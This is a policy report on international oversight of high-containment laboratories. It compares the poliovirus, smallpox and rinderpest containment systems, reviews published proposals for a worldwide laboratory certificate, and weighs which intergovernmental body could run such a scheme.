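A facility may hold only one kind of certificate at a time, but the three certificate columns in GPEI's August update add up to 72, two too many, because the rows for France and Japan each exceed their totals by one. GPEI may have counted one facility in each country under both its new certificate and its old interim one. The interim column can also include expired certificates, so the number of facilities with a valid interim certificate may be lower than 12.

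The other 50 facilities have only a certificate of participation or no certificate at all. Most of them are in four countries. The United States has 22 designated facilities, France has ten, and Russia and China have seven each. Together these countries have 46 of the 70 designated facilities but only one full certificate, which belongs to a French facility. The other 16 countries have 24 facilities, nine of which are fully certified. Twelve of these countries have a single facility, and in six of them it is fully certified.

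Having few laboratories probably helps, since a national authority with only one to certify can give it plenty of attention, but that can't be the whole explanation. Belgium has certified both of its facilities, while India has three and Cuba, Iran and Serbia have one each, and none of those six has a full certificate. The Global Commission credited the first three successful countries with political commitment, suitable laws, mature procedures and enough money.

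The number of facilities planning to keep poliovirus has also fallen, from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 70 in 20 countries in August 2026. South Africa destroyed the infectious material at the only designated facility in WHO's African region. In the United States, 100 facilities have at some point reported virus that would need certification, but only 25 still reported it in 2024. Certification gave laboratories a reason to ask whether they needed the virus, and many decided they did not.

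Part of the American reduction was less complete than it looks. CDC's staff found that laboratories often switched to poliovirus types that the containment rules did not yet cover, and some had to rejoin the scheme when the rules later covered those types. CDC also checked the records of 14 facilities and found that five had listed wild type 1 strains as the weakened vaccine virus. A certifier who relied on their declarations would have missed those strains.

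### Why certification has taken so long

The scheme began before countries were ready for it. GPEI (2016) attributed early delays to short timetables, a lack of national rules for enforcing containment, and too few people who understood either the standard or certification. Many countries were only just choosing a national authority. By August 2020, 32 of the 73 facilities then designated had a certificate of participation, and none had shown full compliance.

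Auditors were scarce because the job requires an unusual combination of skills. CDC's auditors took courses on five ISO standards before they learned the poliovirus standard, and engineers, a veterinarian and wastewater specialists supported them. GPEI usually ran auditor training only once every year or two in each region, with few places, and the pandemic disrupted it. CDC eventually set up its own training programme, which would be harder to justify for a country with one poliovirus laboratory.

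Facilities also need time to correct what auditors find. Early American assessments, held as practice for the formal audits, found failings in more than 60% of the clauses checked in ten of the 16 groups the standard then had. Results improved sharply by the final audit, but the facilities that received interim certificates waited an average of 19 months after applying.

Meanwhile, WHO replaced the third edition with GAPIV in July 2022 and gave facilities three years to switch, so some laboratories that were close to meeting the old standard had more work to do. The certification scheme's rules are also being revised. GPEI's *Containment Guidance and Tools* gave the end of 2025 as the latest date for completing the revision, but by November 2025 the Commission expected to consider it for endorsement in the third quarter of 2026. GAPIV was still an unedited text then, more than three years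 after it took effect, although auditors could use it.

Politics explains many of the remaining gaps. At its meeting in November 2025, the Commission expressed "deep concern" about three countries. Romania had designated a facility but had no national authority to oversee it. In China, none of the seven facilities had even a certificate of participation, and the national authority had been unable to make progress. The Commission lacked information about the 22 facilities in the United States.

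The American problem is likely to last, because the government announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO. In *Navigating change* (2026), Ottendorfer, Haynes Smith and Jorgensen of CDC explain that the agency used to send its certification applications and annual reports to the Global Commission. It is now developing its own framework, which may draw on ISO 35001, and plans to use a national committee for independent assurance. They expected to publish the framework within about six months. CDC also belongs to a group of national authorities that works on common policies without WHO.

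An American certificate under that framework might be as demanding as one under the WHO scheme, but the Global Commission would give other countries no assurance that it was. GPEI's figures for the United States are the same in all four updates from September 2025 to August 2026. Either no facility changed status in those eleven months, or WHO has stopped receiving reports of changes.

No international body can compel these countries to comply. According to GPEI, only facilities with certificates endorsed by the Commission may handle or store eradicated polioviruses. But China's seven facilities remain designated without such certificates, and the Commission has responded by urging faster progress. Even national enforcement can be weak. Some countries have written the containment standard into law, while the United States relies on a voluntary agreement with each facility.

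GPEI has described the end-of-2026 deadline in two ways. Its April 2025 guidance asked each facility to have by then either a full certificate or a time-limited interim one, with a date agreed with the Commission for obtaining the full certificate. In November, GPEI's *Three facilities holding poliovirus achieve full containment certification* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for fully certifying every facility. In August 2026, 60 of the 70 facilities still lacked full certification, and about 50 of those did not meet the April requirement either.

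The Commission warned in November 2025 that containment would probably miss its 2026 milestones without much faster progress. It also thought wild poliovirus type 1 was highly unlikely to stop circulating by the end of 2026, but the containment deadline does not depend on that. In 2026 GPEI's *Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification* repeated the end-of-year expectation, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a change since.

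### Smallpox and its two repositories

Smallpox has a much simpler system. In 1978, after the disease had stopped spreading naturally, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed one person. Countries then reduced the number of laboratories holding the virus to two official repositories, as GPEI recounts in explaining the model for poliovirus. One is at CDC in Atlanta, and the other is at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

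WHO sends international teams of biosafety specialists to both sites, normally every two years, and publishes their reports. A separate WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the live virus. The inspections go further than the poliovirus scheme in one respect, because foreign specialists enter the laboratories and the public can read their findings. They are feasible largely because there are only two sites.

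The system is based on resolutions that WHO's member states pass at the World Health Assembly. These resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states as a treaty does, and WHO cannot shut down a repository that fails an inspection. National law may provide some of the missing legal force. In the United States, smallpox virus is a select agent, so CDC's laboratory also has duties under federal law.

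Member states have not settled whether to destroy the virus. They planned to destroy the last stocks in 1999, then postponed the date so that research on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests could continue. The Assembly decides whether the two laboratories should keep the virus, and WHO inspects how safely they keep it. Inspectors visit only these official repositories, so the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland went uninspected for decades.

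### Rinderpest and its approved holders

Rinderpest killed cattle on a huge scale, and in 2011 it became the second disease that people had eradicated. That year, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) agreed to destroy their stocks of the virus or move them to facilities that the two organisations had approved. FAO and WOAH share responsibility for the remaining virus.

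FAO and WOAH themselves decide which facilities to approve, with advice from a joint committee of experts, and specialists assess applicants' sites. The approved facilities include laboratories that keep virus for research and others that keep vaccine. Ethiopia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first countries with approved facilities. FAO and WOAH publish the names of approved facilities, so outsiders can learn who may keep the virus but little about how well they keep it.

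This arrangement again rests on a decision by member states, and no treaty lets inspectors search for undeclared stocks. Countries report what they hold, and old samples may lie unnoticed in veterinary laboratories. FAO and WOAH have encouraged holders to sequence their samples and then destroy them, as Britain's Pirbright Institute did with its archive in 2019. This leaves fewer places to inspect, although the sequence data remain.

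### Three viruses and laboratories in general

| | Poliovirus | Smallpox | Rinderpest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | 70 facilities in 20 countries | Two repositories | A small number of approved facilities |
| Who visits | National auditors | WHO teams | Specialists acting for FAO and WOAH |
| Who approves | National authority, with the Global Commission's endorsement | World Health Assembly | FAO and WOAH |
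| What the public can see | Certificates by country | Inspection reports | Names of approved facilities |

Each of the three systems covers a named virus, so assessors already know much of what they would otherwise have to work out, including how the infection spreads, how to kill the virus and which laboratories need a visit. A general certificate for high-containment laboratories would have to cover many organisms and a changing list of experiments. Marlow, for example, could pass an audit of its tuberculosis work in March and begin growing a different organism in June.

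Even a named virus is hard to track. The American inventory records poliovirus genetic material, but a laboratory that meets certain conditions can keep it without a certificate. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A system that counts the laboratories holding a virus would miss one that has no stock but could order the synthetic DNA to make it.

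The three systems also deal with few holders. Muluneh and colleagues counted 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories, about 50 times the number of poliovirus facilities. If each laboratory needed two audits of the usual American length, the visits would take about 63,000 auditor-days, or a year's work for roughly 300 people, not counting planning, reports and yearly follow-up. Recruiting and training so many auditors would be difficult but possible. Laboratories correcting their failings and governments unwilling to take part would probably cause longer delays, as they have for poliovirus.

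The most important common feature is that governments had agreed, before any inspection, that these viruses should disappear from the world. Destruction was therefore the default, and anyone who wanted to keep a stock had to explain why. Nobody has made such a political decision about the tuberculosis bacterium, which millions of people carry and hospitals need to grow to diagnose patients. A certifier could check that Marlow handles it safely, but it would make little sense to ask whether the lab should have it.

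The poliovirus model would be easier to apply to a short list of agents that few laboratories have reason to keep, such as the reconstructed 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Governments could require each holder to justify its stock, have a national authority audit it, and send the results to an international panel. They would first have to agree on the list, and the countries with the most to declare might be the least willing to join. The scheme would not cover most high-containment laboratories.

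## What has been proposed for a worldwide laboratory certificate?

Most proposals for international laboratory oversight would not create a certificate. Of six published between 2020 and 2026, only the oldest would have outsiders formally decide whether a laboratory is safe for its particular work. The others would use peer reviews, accident reports, inspections or checks on individual experiments, and most include little detail on what would happen to a laboratory that did badly.

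### Registers, audits and review boards

The oldest plan is *A Guide to Getting Serious About Bio-Lab Safety*, published in War on the Rocks in 2020 by Richard Pilch and Miles Pomper of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They start with data, because no international body routinely records where laboratories are, what they do with which organisms, how reliable their precautions are and who lives nearby. Governments would have to register laboratories with WHO under an expanded version of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which 196 states report dangerous outbreaks. WHO would restrict access to the register and publish only totals and trends. Pilch and Pomper expect no extra paperwork because laboratories already supply the information for other purposes. That looks optimistic, since they also say even the United States has no full list of its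 laboratories.

Registered laboratories would then need "biosafety accreditation". Despite the name, this would be a form of certification, because assessors would decide whether a laboratory and its staff can safely work with a particular organism in a particular way. Staff would need personal certificates for riskier tasks. Assessments could range from peer reviews by a non-governmental group to missions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An international board of scientists would approve high-risk experiments, and a separate policy forum would discuss how many laboratories the world needs.

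King's College London, in its Global BioLabs recommendations, favours an existing standard, ISO 35001. Laboratories doing high-consequence work would adopt it, and someone outside the laboratory would audit them. National regulators could do the audits, but their verdicts would have limited credibility abroad, especially if their country had no record of openness. King's College London therefore suggests peer review by the International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators, which had members from 11 countries in 2023. It does not say whether the reviewers would issue a certificate or could revoke one. In the longer term, it wants an international register, with WHO either inspecting laboratories as it inspects the smallpox repositories or organising teams of outside experts to review them.

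These audits would start from low adoption of ISO 35001. *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, states that none of the laboratories mapped by Global BioLabs had signed the standard. Laboratories don't sign ISO standards, so this presumably means that none had publicly adopted it. More help is becoming available. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) describes a training programme on the standard from INTERCEPTOR, a project that brings together dozens of high-containment laboratories. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) is 139 pages long.

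RAND's own, narrower plan is for an international body, preferably WHO, to count BSL-4 laboratories and develop an oversight framework. Reporting accidents would be compulsory, but assessments of laboratories' capabilities, held every two years, would be voluntary. RAND also wants BSL-4 laboratories built away from large cities, though it acknowledges that moving existing ones would be expensive and that recruiting staff to remote sites may be difficult. The commentary appeared shortly after WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement that mentions laboratory biological risk management only twice, which suggests that governments had little interest in stronger measures.

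In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Patrick and Barton (2024) would ideally like an agency with authority to inspect BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories. They expect rivalry between the major powers to prevent that for now. In the meantime, WHO could encourage peer reviews, and a coalition of willing governments could rate countries by how well their laboratories meet criteria such as ISO 35001. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that began with the G7 countries and whose list of uncooperative jurisdictions became a de facto global standard. A poor rating would matter only if funders, suppliers or foreign partners acted on it. It would also be unfair to a careful laboratory in a badly rated country.

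Other proposals focus on experiments. *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024), the report of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Pathogens Project, presents an international task force's recommendations for research that could plausibly start a pandemic. The task force wants international protocols for collecting samples and for laboratory work, and monitoring at local, national and international levels. Scientists would have to show that research with this pandemic risk is very likely to benefit public health, and would use safer methods where feasible. The report does not call for a laboratory certificate.

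Decroly and colleagues do not ask for a worldwide certificate either. They propose that scientists describe work at BSL-3 and BSL-4 on a standard ten-section form, covering the type of work and the precautions taken. Their proposal has the clearest penalties. Funders would refuse grants to applicants who did not commit to using the form, and journals would reject papers on work done without proper precautions, even if the work was legal where it took place. Laboratories would also record their risk assessments and pathogen sequences in a secure "biological black box" that investigators could consult after an accident.

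This could start without a treaty. But journals receive papers only after the experiments are done, and journals and outside funders have little influence over a laboratory that pays for its own work and publishes nothing, as some defence laboratories and companies probably do.

Another recent plan, by Sabra and colleagues, drew on a structured consultation with 13 experts. Its four components are awareness, training and monitoring, adaptable governance, and stronger treaties, and none of them includes a laboratory certificate.

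| Proposal | What it would examine | Trigger for inclusion | Assessor | What the public would see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War on the Rocks, 2020 | Building, management, staff and experiments | All BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, some BSL-2; certain experiments | Peer reviewers or international missions; a board for experiments | Totals and trends | Refusal of an experiment |
| King's College London, 2023 | Management system | High-consequence work | Foreign regulators; later perhaps WHO | National declarations of which laboratories comply | None stated |
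| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024 | Experiments | Three kinds of research | Local, national and international monitors | Research data, shared promptly | Left to legislation |
| Patrick and Barton, 2024 | Laboratory safeguards | BSL-4 and BSL-3+ | Peers and a coalition; ideally an agency | Country ratings | A poor rating |
| RAND, 2025 | Laboratory capabilities and accidents | BSL-4, for the count | A WHO-led programme | Not stated | None stated |
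| Decroly and colleagues, 2026 | Precautions taken in experiments | BSL-3 and BSL-4 work | Funders and journals | Structured reports on research | Lost grants and rejected papers |

A weaker version of the national declarations in the King's College London plan already exists. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange information each year by submitting forms. King's College London wants these forms to cover BSL-3+ laboratories and state whether each one complies with ISO 35001, and it wants every country to publish them. In 2023, 20 countries with working BSL-4 laboratories submitted the forms, but only nine published them.

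### Label, agent or activity

Every scheme needs a criterion for which laboratories it covers. Biosafety level is the simplest, because an official can apply it without knowing any virology, but countries require different levels for the same work. For example, a scheme limited to BSL-4 would cover diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus in France but not in Bulgaria.

If inspectors visited only BSL-3+ laboratories, a director could also avoid inspection by relabelling the laboratory BSL-3 without changing its work. King's College London wants WHO to write criteria for BSL-3+, which would at least let an inspector challenge the new label.

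Focusing on BSL-4 laboratories may also miss much of the risk. War on the Rocks suggests that they may pose less total risk than BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories because they are fewer and stricter. Decroly and colleagues report that the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak escaped from BSL-3 laboratories several times and from a BSL-4 laboratory once. Much of the argument about the origin of COVID-19 has focused on the BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan, but War on the Rocks points out that scientists there would most likely have studied related coronaviruses in BSL-2 and BSL-3 rooms. A register of BSL-4 laboratories would not have covered those rooms.

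A proposal in War on the Rocks would register every BSL-3 laboratory, plus any BSL-2 laboratory that handles contagious agents that are moderately to severely lethal or have no treatment or vaccine. This would close much of the gap, but it would also cover thousands of laboratories, including hospital rooms used to diagnose tuberculosis.

The alternative is to list agents, as the poliovirus scheme does. But a list covers only named agents, so it would miss unidentified viruses from wild animals and new chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses. New techniques make chimeric viruses easier to build, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' task force warns that adding part of a dangerous virus to a mild one could produce a risky virus.

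Extending the list to anything that contains a piece of a listed virus would cover too much. One approved Ebola vaccine is a livestock virus that rarely harms people and carries an Ebola surface protein, so its makers would need the same clearance as someone working with Ebola itself. Pathogens also tend to stay on a list once they are added. *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (National Academies, 2012) summarises a 2011 workshop at which one participant said that officials usually treat a new pathogen as high-risk and rarely revisit the decision.

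An activity test looks at what scientists intend to do. The Bulletin's task force covers three kinds of research:

- work on pathogens known to be capable of causing a pandemic, if they could now spread well beyond existing infections
- changes to other pathogens that scientists can anticipate will increase their capacity to cause a pandemic
- work on pathogens with unknown characteristics.

This fits the danger better than a label or a list. It would cover a BSL-2 laboratory that tried something too ambitious, which is what worried Undheim, and exempt most hospital laboratories. But someone has to decide what scientists "can anticipate", and experts may disagree. Patrick and Barton note that a single genetic change can make a virus better at replicating but worse at evading the immune system.

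Experts disagree about benefits too. When some scientists made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals, supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccine design. The task force replies that researchers had already found many of the important mutations by safer methods. The scientists who propose an experiment usually understand it best, but they also have careers and grants at stake. The task force therefore wants other people to help weigh the harms against the benefits.

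The most workable arrangement is probably to use biosafety levels and agents to decide which sites must register, and activities to decide which experiments need approval. War on the Rocks combines them in roughly this way, but one of its categories is "recombination research involving a qualifying biological agent or its sequence". Read literally, that could send a good deal of ordinary vaccine research to an international board. Without narrower categories, the board would spend most of its time reviewing research that raises no concerns.

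### Fixed rules and local risk

Many biosafety specialists would object to a worldwide checklist because the right precautions depend on the work. Participants in the 2011 workshop complained that funders who insist on a standard biosafety level stop engineers from considering cheaper but adequate designs. They praised the Global Laboratory Initiative's advice on tuberculosis, which sets precautions for each procedure instead of recommending BSL-3 for most work. A certifier who demanded a BSL-3 suite from every tuberculosis laboratory would deny certificates to clinics that do only low-risk tests, and patients might lose access to diagnosis.

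A standard can avoid this by specifying outcomes. It might require test results showing that no live bacteria leave Marlow's suite in the exhaust air, but let Marlow choose how to achieve that. A clinic whose procedures put almost no bacteria into the air could meet the same requirement far more cheaply.

ISO 35001 lets laboratories choose their own precautions, so it can be used under different national laws, but an audit against it does not establish that those precautions work. Decroly and colleagues add that the standard gives little guidance on measuring risk or on how effective different precautions are.

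Outcome requirements also need evidence, but little exists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' task force found limited data on whether the differences between laboratories' precautions improve safety or waste money. Participants at the 2011 workshop attributed the lack of evidence to scarce funding for applied biosafety research and too few formal systems for reporting accidents. This is a good reason to start RAND's accident reports before anyone writes detailed certificate requirements.

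Some participants still wanted minimum standards, to give laboratories an attainable goal. A few fixed rules could accompany the outcomes, as in the poliovirus standard, which requires a hands-free sink but lets facilities justify most of their controls.

### A certified room and an unapproved experiment

Suppose Marlow starts a virology group in its BSL-3 suite. The group has a virus that infects one animal species and causes no known disease in people. The scientists want to alter the virus's host range, the set of species it can infect, to find out what stops it from spreading more widely.

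The suite has a building certificate because its airflow, filters and seals all passed inspection. The new project changes none of these, so the certificate stays valid. A scheme triggered by biosafety level already covers the suite and would require nothing further. An agent list would not cover the project, because the original virus is not on it and the altered one does not exist yet. An ISO 35001 audit would not settle whether the experiment should go ahead either.

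An activity test would stop the group at this point, because a virus that gains a new host might also become better at infecting people. Under the War on the Rocks plan, Marlow would send the international board a description of the project, the people involved, the scientific need, the risks and benefits, and the safety measures. Marlow would also need a plan for developing tests, treatments or vaccines from the work. The board could accept the proposal, return it for correction or reject it.

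The reviewers might apply the conditions in ACHS's *How to Avoid Human Made Pandemics* (2025), a webinar presentation on the task force's framework. Marlow would have to show that no safer research could achieve the same public-health goals, give adequate assurance of substantial near-term benefits, and have a plausible plan for sharing those benefits fairly worldwide. A scientific reason, such as wanting to know what limits the virus, would not be enough.

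One reviewer asks why the group cannot use a surrogate, such as a particle that carries the virus's surface protein but cannot cause a spreading infection. The scientists reply that surrogates sometimes behave differently from the complete virus, and the task force acknowledges this. The board returns the proposal and asks the scientists to do the surrogate study first, since it may answer most of the question. Marlow's building has not failed any requirement and keeps its certificate, but the experiment cannot begin.

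If the board later approved the full experiment, its inspectors would visit before and during the work, sometimes unannounced. The approval ought to cover only the experiment Marlow described. If the altered virus behaved in a way nobody had predicted, the group should stop until the reviewers had reviewed the experiment again.

All this depends on Marlow sending in the proposal, and a group that believed its change was harmless might never apply. Marlow's management-system certificate could help by requiring a local committee to screen every new project and record why it did or didn't refer the project to the board. An auditor could then sample the committee's decisions, but not projects that nobody brought to the committee.

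## Which intergovernmental body could run a worldwide scheme?

No existing body could run a worldwide scheme now. WHO has the widest legal powers and the most relevant staff, but the United States, which has nearly half of the world's known BSL-3 laboratories, has withdrawn from it. The countries with the most laboratories all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, but its secretariat is tiny. Kazakhstan has been proposing a new agency since 2020, but it has not been created. The most achievable option is probably a shared arrangement. An intergovernmental body would set the standard, national bodies would assess laboratories, and an international panel would review the assessments.

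Any candidate needs legal authority, technical staff, money and the acceptance of the states that hold most high-containment laboratories.

### How a rule could reach a laboratory

Suppose governments want every BSL-3 laboratory, including Marlow's, to hold a certificate. They could write the requirement into a treaty, which would create a duty in international law only for the states that join. The treaty usually wouldn't bind Marlow directly, so Marlow's government would still have to pass a law.

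Governments could instead pass a resolution in an international assembly. Such a resolution is a request, so a government that ignores it may be embarrassed but breaks no law. Resolutions can still work when few states are involved and those states cooperate, as the smallpox inspections show.

A funder, journal or buyer can also require a certificate. If Marlow refuses, it loses the grant, the publication or the sale. A single organisation can introduce this requirement by changing its own terms, without asking any government, and the requirement applies to Marlow directly.

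WHO could also use regulations, which fall somewhere between a treaty and a resolution. Its constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt them by majority vote on a few subjects, including procedures to prevent the international spread of disease. They bind every member that does not opt out in time. The International Health Regulations work this way. The Assembly amended them in May 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 despite 11 rejections and two reservations, according to TWN, an advocacy network. The Assembly could plausibly require laboratory certification in the same way, although some governments would surely object that laboratory safety is a domestic matter.

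| Route | Who must agree | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Each state that joins | States that have joined |
| WHO regulations | A majority of the Assembly | Members that do not opt out |
| WHO resolution | A majority, though members usually seek consensus | Nobody, in law |
| Decision by members of the Biological Weapons Convention | In practice, every state taking part | Members, as a political commitment |
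| Agreement among willing states | Those states | Those states |
| Condition set by a funder, journal or buyer | That organisation | Anyone who wants its money, pages or custom |

Only the convention's route gives every participating state a veto. Treaty negotiators often seek consensus too, but a smaller group of states can write a treaty without the others.

### WHO: broad powers and a shrinking budget

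The World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on laboratory biological risk management, covering both biosafety and biosecurity, in May 2024. *Extracts from document EB154/2024/REC/1 for consideration by the Seventy-seventh World Health Assembly* (WHO, 2024) contains the text that WHO's Executive Board had recommended. In that text, governments call on one another to adopt national strategies, train staff, regulate the possession and transfer of the most dangerous agents, and share information about laboratories and accidents. In the preamble, they also recognise that a release from a drug manufacturer or other private facility could have global consequences.

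The text gives each government a lot of discretion. All the requests apply "in accordance with national context and priorities", and WHO gives technical help only to countries that ask for it.

In the passage most useful for certification, governments ask WHO's director-general to convene discussions on "consensus-based baselines for enabling objective assessment" of facilities that work with microbes, and for reporting incidents. Agreed baselines could supply the firm requirements that WHO's laboratory manual mostly lacks. But the director-general is only asked to convene discussions, and the baselines are supposed to take account of how far each country's programme has developed. Progress reports to the Assembly are due in 2026, 2028 and 2030.

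Much of the follow-up has been guidance. The trade magazine MLO's *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance* describes a revised document that emphasises a biosafety committee in each institution, with national oversight. WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office went further in a draft regional resolution, *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* (2025), which urges governments to designate a national regulator that can enforce laboratory rules and to fund it steadily. The draft also expresses concern that many countries in the region have no comprehensive regulatory mechanisms. A certification scheme that relied on national assessors would first have to help those countries establish them.

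The International Health Regulations treat laboratories mainly as places that diagnose disease. Governments must be able to get samples tested, and they must notify WHO of events that could become international emergencies, whatever the source. This includes outbreaks that begin in a laboratory, but probably not spills that infect nobody. Countries also report on their own biosafety measures, and the 2024 resolution cites gaps that these reports and other evaluations revealed. The regulations do not give WHO the power to enter or certify laboratories.

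The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, would not change that, because its two references to laboratory risk management create no inspections. Countries cannot sign it until they agree an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines. WHO announced that members would bring the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 or to a special session in 2026. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced agreement, as news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports, and negotiators have scheduled three more for January to March.

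The annex could eventually matter more for certification than the agreement's text on laboratories. Negotiators are still discussing what laboratories would do in the sharing system. If they restricted samples to laboratories that met a biosafety standard, a virology group at Marlow would have a strong reason to seek an assessment. The rule would not cover laboratories that collected their own samples.

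WHO would struggle to pay for much of this. It acknowledges in the *Executive Overview* of its results that a shortage of funds slowed programmes, weakened surveillance and limited technical support, which the 2024 resolution promises to countries that request it. WHO now plans to work with fewer staff. It has biosafety specialists, but the small teams that inspect the smallpox repositories are not set up to inspect thousands of laboratories.

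The United States was long WHO's largest funder, but the one-year notice period for its withdrawal has ended. It also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. New WHO regulations would not bind the United States unless it chose to accept them. China, Russia, India and the European countries with many laboratories remain members, so a WHO scheme could still cover a large share of the world's high-containment work.

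RAND nevertheless favours WHO because it can obtain commitments from almost every country, but RAND's plan would need the World Health Assembly's approval. Its fallback is to expand existing threat-reduction programmes, through which governments help other countries secure dangerous biological materials. The expansion could start without waiting for WHO, though the donor governments would probably have more influence over the result than the countries they help.

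### WOAH and FAO: standards for animal pathogens

A scheme limited to human health would leave out foot-and-mouth virus, African swine fever virus and other organisms that can ruin farmers without making people ill. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) already has a standard for managing biological risk in its manual for veterinary laboratories, and it designates reference laboratories for particular diseases.

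WOAH's standards have extra influence because World Trade Organization rules refer to them in disputes over restrictions on animal imports. But this influence covers only trade in animals and their products. If a university kept viruses in an uncertified laboratory, other countries could not easily refuse beef from that country on those grounds, unless they could show that the laboratory put the cattle at risk.

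FAO mostly helps governments build up their agricultural and veterinary services. Sabra and colleagues list a stepwise programme for livestock biosecurity among its tools. On a farm, biosecurity largely means keeping disease out of the herd. FAO has practical experience in countries with weak veterinary services, but it has no general power to license or close laboratories.

WOAH and FAO approve the facilities that hold rinderpest virus, so they know how to judge a laboratory's application. Extending this to other animal pathogens would require many more assessors and new money from members or donors. Governments that wanted to get rid of rinderpest virus might also be less willing to let outsiders decide who may keep foot-and-mouth disease virus, because laboratories need it for diagnosis and vaccines.

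Dividing the work by host would also leave some laboratories subject to two schemes. If Marlow added a project on bovine tuberculosis, which infects both cattle and people, the same suite might need separate assessments under the WHO and WOAH schemes. The two schemes' auditors could easily disagree about a filter or a waste procedure. A joint standard would avoid most of these problems.

### The Biological Weapons Convention's small support unit

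The Biological Weapons Convention has an Implementation Support Unit within the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office. The unit helps organise meetings and, since 2006, has compiled and shared the members' yearly forms. Patrick and Barton call its resources and staff "meager", and it has only ever had a handful of posts. It has no authority to judge whether a form is accurate or to inspect the laboratory the form describes.

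The Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention is an attractive candidate because the convention's members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the main European countries that host laboratories. But members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new task or a larger budget. Decades of talks have not produced a system for verifying compliance with the convention's ban on biological weapons.

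The Biological Weapons Convention also covers the wrong subject, since it bans weapons and a hospital that grows tuberculosis bacteria carelessly does not violate it. If a disarmament body issued biosafety certificates, withdrawing one might look like an accusation of making weapons, and governments would probably fight much harder over minor faults such as a cracked seal.

### Kazakhstan's proposed agency

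Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety at the UN General Assembly in September 2020. Kazakhstan originally wanted a specialised agency accountable to the UN Security Council. The council's five permanent members all have high-containment laboratories, and this arrangement would have given them great influence over any action against them. A conference summary from Kazakhstan (2022) lists climate change, new pathogens and the destructive use of biotechnology among the reasons for the agency.

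The plan has since moved closer to the convention. In Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024), the agency would belong to the convention's members but would report to the Security Council when international peace and security were at issue. "Safety" in the agency's name became "security" because states discussing the plan at the UN preferred it. The Trench's *Biological weapons*, a disarmament blog commentary, points out that Kazakh and Russian each use one word for both ideas.

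Kazakhstan would give the agency several jobs:

- take over the support unit's yearly forms, along with the staff and money for handling them
- run a fund and a database for technical help, especially to developing countries
- provide emergency help to a state that says it has been exposed to biological weapons, without waiting for the Security Council
- host a group of scientific advisers
- verify compliance with the convention, once members have agreed how to do it.

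Members would first accept the verification role in principle and negotiate the methods later. Compulsory and voluntary contributions would together cover the costs, but the paper gives no total. The paper does not propose certifying laboratories, so certification would be an extra function, and governments would have to decide whether a security agency should assess laboratories' airflow and staff training.

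In November 2024 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution led by Kazakhstan. The resolution encouraged the convention's working group to consider "the possibility of an international agency for biological security". The Trench reports the reservations that followed. The European Union thought it premature to endorse one solution. The United States wanted a self-governing organisation with a mandate distinct from those of the health bodies. Switzerland and Singapore preferred to leave the matter to the working group. Singapore also wanted the agency to investigate violations without outside interference.

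Meanwhile, the working group was moving towards a more piecemeal approach. Its chair's draft report of October 2025 proposed separate mechanisms for international assistance and scientific advice, each with its own terms of reference. The Trench expects this process to continue after the convention's 2027 review conference and most likely after the next one, five years later. Someone would eventually have to combine the mechanisms into an organisation. The commentary suggests that Kazakhstan use its plan as a testbed, inviting researchers to develop designs that other states could study without taking a diplomatic position.

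Kazakhstan is still seeking partners for the agency. In Moscow in May, it discussed promoting the agency with Russia, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and Russia Hold Interagency Consultations on Biological Security* (2026). On 10 November the foreign minister, Mukhtar Tleuberdi, again asked other countries to help create it, according to *Казахстан выступил за создание международного агентства по биобезопасности* (2026), by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Russian support removes one possible veto. It may also make the US government less willing to support the plan, since it believes that Russia has a secret biological weapons programme, as Patrick and Barton note.

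| Candidate | Legal authority | Technical staff | Money | Acceptance by the main laboratory holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Can adopt binding regulations, but has only guidance on general laboratory safety | Biosafety specialists and small inspection teams | Under severe pressure | Good except in the United States |
| WOAH and FAO | Standards for animal health; approval of rinderpest holders | Veterinary specialists | Would need new funds | Established for rinderpest, untested for a general scheme |
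| Convention's support unit | Can collect and share forms | A handful | Very little | All are members, and any can block |
| Kazakhstan's agency | None until states create it | None yet | None yet | Interest in an agency, but reservations about this model |

### One agency or a shared arrangement

Kazakhstan argues that one agency would save money, simplify management and prevent duplication. In Marlow's project on bovine tuberculosis, for example, one agency could audit the suite once and keep one record. A stronger argument is that an agency with its own inspectors would not depend on governments to judge their own laboratories. It would also be clear who had approved a laboratory that later had a serious accident.

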